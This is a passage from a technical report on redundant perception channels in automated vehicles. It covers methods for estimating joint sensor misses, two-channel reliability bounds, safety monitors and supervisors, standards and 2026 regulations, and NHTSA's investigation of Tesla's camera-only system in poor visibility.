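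A simpler method uses the sensors' majority vote as the reference. If most sensors detect a road user and one does not, the method records a miss for that one. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes this as the option most likely to remain affordable over billions of kilometres, but found no published use of it on real vehicle data. The vote is wrong when most of the sensors fail together. If camera and lidar both miss a road user that the radar detects, the method wrongly records a ghost for the radar.

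### Labels from a stronger model

A labelling program that runs after the drive can use a much larger network than the car can, and it can also use later frames. A pedestrian whom both channels miss at 60 metres is often easy to recognise at 15 metres, and the program can then trace that person back through the earlier frames. *Failing to Learn* used a related idea to search for misses in unlabelled video, using image sequences and pairs of cameras.

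People then only have to check the objects that the program reports but both channels miss. Rejecting a reported object that doesn't exist takes a person a few seconds, so the developer can set the program to report doubtful objects too.

The main problem is objects that the program misses, because a program with high overall accuracy can still miss most of the objects that both channels miss. Suppose a recording contains a million objects and both channels miss 1,000 of them. The program misses 900 objects, so it finds 99.91%. If those 900 are all among the 1,000, the test reports 100 joint misses instead of 1,000. A developer therefore needs to know what share of the joint misses the program finds. A failure-free test has to be twice as long if the program finds half of them, and ten times as long if it finds a tenth.

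Gottschalk and colleagues suggest comparing the automatic results with human labels on a moderate number of frames. This works for errors that are common enough to appear in the sample. If joint misses occur once in a million frames, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none, and the developer then cannot estimate what share of them the program finds.

Most of the evidence that automatic labels work comes from training. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), networks trained on them were competitive with networks trained on human labels on two standard image collections, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of labels. But a network learns from thousands of examples of each object, so a few missing labels do little harm. A test for rare failures cannot tolerate such gaps. The 2021 review likewise notes that automatic references in general can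 contain inaccuracies that are too rare to matter in a small test but likely to matter over the distances that a safety case requires.

The program may also share the channels' blind spots, such as gaps in the training data or in the list of object types, and a larger network does not help with either. If it works from the car's own sensor data, it cannot independently check the sensors or where they are mounted, or label a child hidden behind a van.

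A drone or a camera on a lamp post avoids that last problem because it can see behind the van, although treetops and bridges block a drone's view. Satellite positioning can locate test vehicles to within a few centimetres, but other road users don't carry the equipment, and a pedestrian who wears it in a backpack looks different to the sensors. Developers can add better sensors to the car itself, but automated vehicles often carry the best available already. All these references cover small areas or few road users, so they are better suited to estimating how many objects the automatic labels miss than to replacing those labels.

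### Choosing which frames to label

If joint failures cluster in difficult scenes, labelling more of those scenes should reveal more failures for the same money. To keep the estimate unbiased, the tester gives every frame a known chance of selection and weights each failure by one divided by that chance, so a joint failure in a frame with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 failures.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100 million frames and a program marks one million of them as difficult. The developer labels all the difficult frames and one in a hundred of the ordinary ones, about two million in total, and finds 100 joint failures, all in the difficult frames. By the zero-failure rule, the 99 million ordinary frames could contain up to about 300 more, so the total is between 100 and about 400. This estimate takes 2% of the cost of labelling every frame. Two million frames chosen at random would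 have contained only a handful of joint failures.

The saving disappears when the goal is to prove that the joint failure rate is very low. Showing that joint failures in ordinary frames alone stay within p_tol takes almost 3/p_tol labels from those frames, about as many as a direct test of the whole system. Anyone who labels fewer has to assume that the program recognises almost every scene in which both channels fail.

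Gottschalk and colleagues suggest selecting frames using the networks' own uncertainty and programs that detect unusual scenes. However, both channels can be wrongly certain that the road is empty, and selection by uncertainty leaves such frames out.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) instead selects places where a real object would change the car's decision. Its method finds these places by adding hypothetical objects to the scene, then examines them more closely, even if the first detector reported nothing there. On nuScenes and two Argoverse datasets, it found 42%, 51% and 76% of the decision-relevant objects that the first detector had missed. This was two to five times as many as were found by two methods that only re-examined existing detections.

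The researchers also deleted correct detections and tested whether the method could find those objects again. It recovered 93% to 97% of them, but it left between a quarter and almost three fifths of the real misses undetected. Objects that the detector had found are easier to find again than objects it missed, so a test with artificial misses makes any recovery method look better than it is.

A developer can also divide the safety target into two parts that are easier to measure. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car is allowed at most one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic data show that it meets an obstacle at most once per 100 km, the car can meet the target if its perception fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 encounters, and only those need labels. Collecting them in ordinary traffic would still take 300,000 km, the same distance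 that the zero-failure rule requires for a direct test, but the developer could stage them on a test track.

The method works best for rare hazards. Under the low German estimate, perception must cause no more than one death per 5 billion km. For a hazard that occurs once in a million kilometres, both channels must not fail together more than once in 5,000 encounters, which takes 15,000 encounters to prove. If a car passes a pedestrian every kilometre, the proof takes 15 billion encounters.

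Staged tests can cover weather in a similar way. Berk and colleagues propose measuring on a proving ground how rain, temperature and light affect the error rate, then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. Collecting a million frames of snow through ordinary driving would take 20 million frames in a region where it snows 5% of the time. But engineers have to know the relevant conditions in advance and can test only a limited number of combinations, so they may miss joint failures that occur only when several conditions coincide. Artificial rain may also affect the sensors differently from real rain.

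### Simulated scenes

A simulator places every object in the scene, so the ground truth is complete and needs no manual labelling. Developers can therefore detect joint misses, and they can generate dangerous scenes that would take years to record.

The results are only useful if the simulated channels fail together as often as the real ones do. Suppose a developer models rain by adding random noise to the camera images and separate random noise to the lidar measurements. Each channel's failure rate may match the real one perfectly, but the simulated failures would be nearly independent because the noise was added separately. In a real downpour, the same heavy gust impairs both sensors at once. Detecting the mistake would require counting joint failures on real roads, which is the measurement the simulation was supposed to replace.

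According to Berk and colleagues, a simulation is valid only if engineers know beforehand which effects matter and show that the simulation reproduces them. In 2018 they knew of no comprehensive method that met both conditions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also found it unclear whether anyone could justify treating a simulation as equivalent to the real world.

Gottschalk and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest generative adversarial networks, which learn from real recordings to make synthetic images look real, and cite proofs that such networks approach the true relationship as data and network size grow. They also list remaining gaps, including the limited number of object models and variety of environments. Realistic images don't fill those gaps. Developers who didn't think of an overturned lorry when recording the training data probably didn't build one for the simulator either.

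A compromise is to insert faults, such as a frozen camera image or missing lidar points, into recordings of real traffic. This tests how well the remaining channel performs, but it doesn't measure how often both channels fail for the same reason, because the tester decides when each fault occurs.

### Extrapolating from near-misses

Joint misses that last a single frame are far more common than those that last long enough to cause a crash. A developer could therefore count the short ones and extrapolate to the long ones.

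Suppose a labelled recording contains 10,000 joint misses, and half of the remaining misses end with each additional frame. About 625 then last at least five frames, and extrapolating the trend gives an expected 0.02 misses that last at least twenty. A modest amount of data would then give strong evidence that long misses are rare, provided that they have the same causes as short ones.

But suppose ten of the 10,000 involve a kind of object that neither channel has learned to recognise, so both miss it for as long as it is in view. Among the 600 or so misses of at least five frames, those ten do not stand out. Among the misses of at least twenty frames, they are practically the only ones, and they are about 500 times as frequent as the trend predicts. Near-misses give engineers good clues for removing errors, but the most dangerous joint failures may not follow the same trend.

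### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian test can use earlier evidence from design reviews, simulations and previous versions, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, and engineers rarely have grounds for one. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the joint failure probability is at most ε". The method uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with the statement.

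For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to find. With probability g, the prior confidence, the joint failure probability is exactly ε, the highest value the statement allows. Otherwise it is just above p_tol, which makes an unacceptable system as hard to expose as possible. After N trials without a joint failure, the probability that the system meets its target is at least

g(1 − ε)^N / [g(1 − ε)^N + (1 − g)(1 − p_tol)^N]

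The table shows how long the test must be for this probability to reach 95% if ε is a tenth of p_tol. The distances apply to the low German estimate.

| Prior confidence g | Failure-free trials | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7/p_tol | 29 billion km |
| 50% | 3.3/p_tol | 16 billion km |
| 80% | 1.7/p_tol | 8.7 billion km |
| 90% | 0.8/p_tol | 4.1 billion km |

Good prior evidence can eliminate most of the test driving, but even with 90% confidence, more than four billion kilometres remain. The trials also need ground truth.

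The method keeps engineers from choosing a convenient prior, but they can still overstate g. If their confidence comes from a simulation that lacks the objects both channels miss, the formula gives a precise answer based on a false premise. Confidence is easier to justify when one channel is simple enough for engineers to prove its behaviour. Strigini and Fenton, who reviewed software reliability assessment in the 1990s, wrote that refined mathematics cannot replace factual knowledge, though it can help people draw more accurate conclusions from what they know.

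### Assumptions and failure modes

| Method | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | The dependence between channels is known, usually zero | Some objects are hard for every channel, so the estimate is far too low |
| Estimation without ground truth | The model describes the dependence correctly | Several models fit the data but imply different joint failure rates |
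| Labels from a stronger model | The program finds most objects that both channels miss | Shared sensors, training data or object lists hide the same objects from it |
| Targeted sampling | Few joint failures occur in frames that look ordinary | Both channels are wrong and certain |
| Staged tests | Engineers know the relevant hazards and conditions | An untested combination defeats both channels |
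| Simulation | The simulator reproduces the shared causes of failure | It lacks a rare object, or impairs each sensor separately |
| Extrapolation from near-misses | Rare, long failures have the same causes as common, short ones | Another cause dominates among the long failures |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The stated prior confidence is justified | The earlier evidence has the same blind spots as the channels |

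## Pairing a neural network with a simpler second channel

The neural network has to tell a cyclist from a signpost and estimate how each object is moving, but a second channel that only has to prevent collisions mainly needs to detect whether something solid is in the car's path. Engineers can keep a program for that task simple enough to work out mathematically when it succeeds and when it fails, so they don't have to rely on testing alone.

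Neural detectors usually find and classify objects in one step, so difficulty classifying an object can make the network miss it altogether. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian. A program that does not learn from data also cannot share the gaps in the network's training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds such a program to AI perception as a backup for unfamiliar scenes.

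### A channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to put an upper limit on the failure probability of such a pair without assuming that the two channels fail independently. The idea goes back to the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands. A demand is a situation in which the system has to act, such as an overheating reactor or an obstacle in front of a car. The second system was hard-wired and so simple that engineers could plausibly claim it had no design faults. Either system could shut down the reactor.

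Suppose channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has five steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
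3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. A failure of A on a particular demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect.
5. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is then the product of the two:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

p_B is not a failure rate, so this is not the product rule for independent channels, although it looks like it. With two ordinary channels, the calculation would also need the covariance of their difficulty functions. That term isn't needed here because step 3 already allows for the worst possible dependence.

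The argument takes p_A and p_B as known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻²:

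10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2×10⁻⁵

By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this directly would take about 150,000 demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 for p_A. Improving the channels further would achieve little. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

An alternative is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, the doubts add up to 15%. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are linked. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

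### Perfect software, imperfect sensors

Estimating p_B is difficult even for simple software. The evidence consists mainly of mathematical proofs and tests without failures, and a single failure disproves perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assigning them. All cars in a fleet run the same program, so a p_B of 1% means there is a 1% chance that every car has a faulty backup, not that one backup in a hundred is faulty.

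Sensors are a harder problem for perception. A lidar program can be free of faults and still miss a van in fog because too little laser light returns. Such failures depend on the scene, so step 4 no longer holds. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the link between a sensor signal and the real event as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

Separating the two causes gives a limit that applies to perception:

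P(both miss) ≤ P(A misses and the lidar data are inadequate) + p_A × p_B

Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and p_B is one in 1,000, so their product is 10⁻⁷. If the lidar data are inadequate for 5% of the obstacles that the network misses, the first term is 5×10⁻⁶, which is 50 times larger. Proving the software correct does not reduce that term. Engineers have to measure it by counting joint failures, or keep the car out of conditions where the lidar data are inadequate.

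### Synergistic Redundancy

Bansal and colleagues restricted the conditions. In their design, Baidu's driving software Apollo does the normal driving with neural networks. A separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering, a program that groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry and does not classify them. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo's perception has missed, and the car is at risk of hitting it, the safety layer brakes.

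In earlier work, the researchers had derived the distance within which Depth Clustering is certain to detect an obstacle. With the lidar in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

For the back of a saloon car, which Bansal and colleagues take to be 0.75 metres high, this distance is 21 metres. A car that brakes hard can stop within it from about 64 km/h, so that is the maximum safe speed. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the same formulas give a distance of 9 metres and a maximum safe speed of 41 km/h.

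The guarantee holds only if the obstacle is too wide to fit between two laser beams and each pulse returns from the first object it meets. Fog and heavy rain can violate the second condition, so the car has to slow down. A rule of thumb in the paper reduces the maximum speed to about a third in haze (roughly 20 km/h for the saloon) and a tenth in dense fog (roughly 6 km/h).

If slowing down is not enough, the safety layer commands Apollo to stop the car safely. The design then relies again on the channels not failing together, because the neural networks must work in the same fog that has disabled the lidar program. The car must also detect how dense the fog is, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

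The researchers tested the design in a simulator, with a car approaching a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away. Up to the maximum safe speed, a car whose network was made to miss the vehicle did as well as one that braked from the first moment. Because the misses were artificial, the test doesn't measure how often the network and the lidar program would miss the same obstacle.

### Safety supervisors

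Braking is not always safe, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a supervisor that can also steer the car to a safe place, using simpler methods than the main channel.

The supervisor runs internal and external checks. Internal checks cover the main channel, for instance whether the car is following the path the channel planned. External checks cover the traffic situation, for instance whether the car is too close to the vehicle in front. The supervisor takes over if it detects a critical fault, or if the estimated risk over the next few seconds is too high and the main channel does not respond.

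One of the supervisor's inputs is the main channel's list of nearby objects. A check that uses only this list cannot reveal a pedestrian who is missing from it, so the design also gives the supervisor its own sensors. Törngren and colleagues leave open whether the supervisor could compensate for the main channel's perception errors, because a simpler and more cautious detector might report objects that do not exist. They give neither channel the task of detecting common-cause faults during driving. They rely on careful design to protect against these faults and do not estimate how often both channels would fail together.

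### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, but not for the position of a lane, because three systems may give three different answers. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes Mobileye's solution, in which a primary system and a fallback system each predict the lane and a guardian checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car follows the primary if the guardian accepts its prediction and the fallback otherwise.

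For a braking decision, this is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which necessarily agrees with one of them.

For lanes, the combination can fail in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
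- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each requires at least two systems to fail. If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the total probability is at most 3ε². For an ε of one in 1,000, the limit is three failures in a million trials. A correlation of 0.01 between the failures of each pair of systems would raise the limit to 33 in a million.

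Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explicitly assume independence in their theorem, and Mobileye relies on the same assumption when it multiplies miss probabilities for True Redundancy. Littlewood and Rushby's argument cannot replace that assumption here, because it requires a channel that might be perfect, and nobody claims that the guardian might be.

The presentation also gives a reason to train a separate system for each sensor. In a toy example with two signals that are easy to learn and one that is hard, a single network trained on all three quickly reaches an error rate of ε using the easy signals. Few errors then remain to learn from, so learning the hard signal takes about 1/ε times as long as it would alone. Training separately avoids this delay, and a majority vote then reduces the error rate to the order of ε². This example also assumes that the three signals have independent errors.

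### When a better network makes the monitor less effective

A monitor that triggers emergency braking may prevent a smaller share of a network's crashes after the network is updated. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that a network can improve mainly by avoiding the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. So if the monitor prevented 75% of the old network's crashes, the developer can't reliably calculate the car's new crash rate just by measuring the updated network's crash rate and dividing it by four.

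The researchers trained a neural network to drive in a simulated city and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar and no machine learning. They ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the trips with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic and network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
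|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the extra training eliminated 0.21 crashes per kilometre, but the monitor also prevented 0.21 fewer. With twice as many vehicles, the better network made the car as a whole crash 18% more often. Averaged over all four traffic levels, a developer who assumed the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%.

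These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The effect is not inevitable, since better camera detectors reduced the number of pedestrians that both channels missed in the nuScenes comparison. But a developer cannot rule it out without testing the network and monitor together after every update. Littlewood and Rushby's limit avoids the problem because p_B does not depend on which demands A fails on. However, the limit requires a monitor that might be perfect, and this one failed to prevent about a quarter or more of the crashes with every version of the network.

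### False alarms and disagreements

The monitor in that experiment raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, this is roughly two to six alarms a minute, although successive alarms may have the same cause. The simulation did not include crashes caused by needless braking.

A monitor can prevent a crash only when the main channel fails, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Suppose the network misses a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 km and the monitor reports one that isn't there once in 1,000 km. The car then brakes needlessly about 100 times for every time the monitor is needed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause misses is acceptable. For flaws that could cause false alarms, they suggest the chance may have to be one in a million if false alarms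 are dangerous and tests have not shown them to be rare.

An incident on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 shows how hard it is to set the rules for a monitor. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's software worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

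In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect the low level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The signal was discarded because one of those computers still counted as healthy, although its commands were not reaching the pumps.

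A simple safety layer can also make driving smoother. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a rule-based layer that checked the plans of a learned driving program reduced simulated collisions by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Because this layer checks plans, not perception, the result is little evidence of how many false detections an obstacle detector would add.

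Perception channels of different kinds also differ on many unimportant details, such as the exact edge of a parked car. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that these differences can repeatedly trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Synergistic Redundancy avoids some of these stops by braking only for missed obstacles that the car might hit. The BMW system that Werling and colleagues describe normally follows a channel that fuses all sensors, and switches to a safe fallback path only if at least two individual sensor channels indicate that the safety limits are violated. This prevents a false detection by a single sensor from triggering the fallback, but it also prevents the system from switching to the fallback for a real hazard that only one sensor detects.

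## Redundant perception in safety standards and in vehicles on the road

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, lets developers replace one very reliable element with two that meet less demanding requirements. The standard grades safety requirements from A (the mildest) to D. Under its 2018 edition, a developer may split a D requirement between two elements that each meet only B, provided the developer shows, with an analysis of dependent failures, that the two are sufficiently independent.

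The grades describe how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test an element. The numerical limit on random hardware failures is unchanged and still applies to the two elements together. Splitting the requirement therefore does not justify multiplying the miss rates of two neural networks, even though the split resembles the product rule.

For the analysis, engineers list the causes that could disable both elements, such as a shared power supply, and show how the design prevents them. Two copies of one program generally fail this test because they contain the same mistakes. The standard doesn't require an estimate of β, the common-cause share that the checklist in IEC 61508 provides. For perception, the list could include a shared training set, but removing the listed causes may leave most of the correlation. The letter networks that had no data, architecture or starting recipe in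 common still had an error correlation of 0.58.

A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a snowstorm usually has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, since its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such failures and requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger them and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, deals specifically with AI components. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. Its main author, Philip Koopman, had asked Mobileye to demonstrate its assumptions. Developers can use redundancy in their arguments under all of these standards, but none sets a maximum error correlation. The developer and the assessor have to decide how much evidence of independence is enough.

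### Vehicle rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to an agreement that includes the United States. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it, according to a notification from the United Nations (2026).

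Both versions rely on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The draft global regulation set no numerical performance level and required no specific technology, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The European suppliers' association CLEPA, some of whose members sell sensors, calls the adopted framework "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). A carmaker can therefore apply for approval of a camera-only system, but its safety case must convince the authority.

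The rules may soon need to cover cars that have no separate perception systems to test. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, according to a list of UN documents at GlobalAutoRegs. Japan's concerns include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. The model may receive data from many sensors without producing a list of detected objects for any of them.

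The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the European Commission (2026) amended them in March 2026. The 2022 text lists "redundancy with a separate system" and "diversity of systems performing the same function" as possible design provisions. A manufacturer that chooses a backup has to explain the level of redundancy, how the car switches over and how effective the backup is. The provision doesn't require a count of joint failures.

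The approval authority also simulates a fault in individual units and checks how the car reacts. Neither this test nor inserting faults into recordings measures how often the same downpour makes both channels fail.

A footnote in the EU rules gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative target, though manufacturers may justify another measure. The figures here assume that perception may use up the whole allowance, that every joint failure kills one person, and that each trial lasts one hour. If a manufacturer also assumes that two channels fail independently, each may fail once in about 3,200 hours, and a failure-free test takes about 12,000 hours per channel. If the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.01, the test takes about 370,000 hours. The authority has to check that the safety argument is "understandable and logical", so whether it accepts the shorter test depends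 on how closely it questions the assumption of independence.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA invited comments on the UN draft in January 2026 (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026), but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into US law. On 31 July, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases and testing methods, but none is specifically about redundant sensing.

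Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that a safety case without independent assessment could become a documentation exercise. It cited a December 2024 survey in which 59% of adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and 20% somewhat supported one. Such a test could expose common misses, but if used to test the whole car, it would have the same limits as any other direct test when failures are rare.

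China's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. The meeting report, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), doesn't mention redundant sensing.

A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171, covers supervised driver assistance, which leaves a person responsible for the driving. UNECE, the UN body behind it, describes its provisions as technologically neutral too. None of these places has a clear legal requirement for a second type of sensor, so manufacturers have largely decided for themselves whether to include one.

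### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla uses cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. In August 2026 its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued that camera-only systems reach their safety limit well before they are good enough to drive without a person at the wheel. The French article *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* summarises the reasoning: cameras provide colour and fine detail, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar measures speed directly.

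The measurements described earlier, at night and on the nuScenes recordings, support the claim that lidar finds objects that cameras miss. They do not show how well a camera-only system could perform, because the networks tested were research models and a carmaker with far more data may do much better.

The first argument for using cameras alone is that they are cheap enough to fit to every car, and a large fleet encounters more rare objects. In a post that NHTSA later quoted, Tesla said its fleet drove half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, roughly 350 times Waymo's current daily mileage. If a network misses overturned lorries because it was trained on too few examples, more recordings may help more than a second sensor whose network was trained on equally few. More recordings help less when the sun blinds the camera.

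The second argument is that disagreement between sensors creates new errors. When the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to select which result to use, and a wrong selection can lead to a crash even though one sensor was correct.

A majority vote can make more errors than the best single model, as it did in Machida's digit test. A radar that often detects ghost objects poses a similar problem. If the car always acts on the radar when the two sensors disagree, it may brake needlessly far more often than it avoids a crash, but if it always follows the camera, the radar is useless.

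The objection is therefore strong against a poor radar combined with cameras by a crude rule, but weaker against a sensor with few ghosts or software that weighs how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions. Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because the car can slow down while it takes more measurements. Leaving out radar avoids the conflict, but it also removes a way to detect hazards that the cameras miss.

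Camera-only perception also involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which changes it had made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether those changes had affected the number of missed detections.

### The investigation into Tesla in poor visibility

That question comes from the most relevant official investigation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that FSD used both radar and cameras until 2021, when it switched to cameras alone.

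NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which is required before a recall (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026). In the document opening that analysis, NHTSA (2026) estimated that it covered 3.2 million vehicles and listed nine incidents, one of them fatal.

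The alleged defect is a failure to detect when visibility has become too poor and warn the driver in time. The conditions include glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA excludes ordinary rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can handle, so the nine crashes do not cover every condition that makes a camera less reliable.

The driver is in effect the second channel of a supervised system. But fog and low sun impair human eyes as well as cameras, and a driver who has come to trust the system may be looking elsewhere. If a driver normally corrects 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, but only 80 when visibility is poor and the warning comes late, each error becomes 20 times as likely to end in a crash. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene.

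A second sensor could help here even if it never controlled the brakes. A program that judges visibility from the camera images may fail when those images are poor. If radar detects a vehicle ahead that the camera doesn't, that is a separate reason to warn the driver. Whether this would have prevented any of the nine crashes is unknown.

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 asks for evidence that could narrow the question:

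- Tesla's tests in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change, and any comparisons between versions or sensor configurations
- the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between the first sight of fog or another obstruction, its recognition by the system and the warning to the driver
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime

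In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system but doesn't describe its contents, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers found.

Tesla has an update meant to address glare, called direct photon counting, which a company representative mentioned on an earnings call in early 2025. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. The agency also asked whether several public statements are accurate, including Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's reply is due by 12 August 2026.

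Nine crashes cannot establish that cameras alone are less safe. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, and the sample does not include crashes that false radar detections might have caused. The total distance driven is also missing, so NHTSA asks in its letter for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

### What crash records leave out

To learn about redundancy from a crash, an investigator has to know what each channel detected beforehand, and public records seldom include this. Under the 2022 EU rules, an automated car records events such as an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a system failure. It stores the reason, date, time, position and software version for each event, but the rules don't require it to record which sensors had detected the object. Consumer Reports has asked for American crash reports to include system failures, remote assistance and miles driven,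 but its list doesn't cover individual sensors either.

Three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure in 2026, and the cause is hard to determine from public data. All three kinds of sensor may have failed to register the closure, which would be a joint miss. Or they may have measured every cone correctly while the software misinterpreted them, in which case the error might have nothing to do with the sensors. The successes of redundancy are even harder to find in public data than its failures, because if lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera misses and the car brakes in time, there is no crash to report.

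Near misses are more frequent than crashes, and regulators are considering how to use them. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a UN group with a study that tested warning signs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. But a car that relies on its own perception to calculate distances cannot record a near miss with a pedestrian whom none of its perception channels detected.

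### Why fleet comparisons do not isolate redundancy

Waymo's published injury crash rate up to June 2026 is well below that of human drivers in the same areas, which is good evidence about the safety of its service as a whole. The difference between Waymo's and Tesla's figures cannot be attributed to lidar and radar, because the two systems differ in too many other ways.

| | Waymo's driverless service | Tesla's supervised system |
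|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for the driving | None in the car | A driver who has to watch the road |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Where it drives | Selected cities, with almost no snow in the main ones | Wherever Tesla offers it, including motorways |
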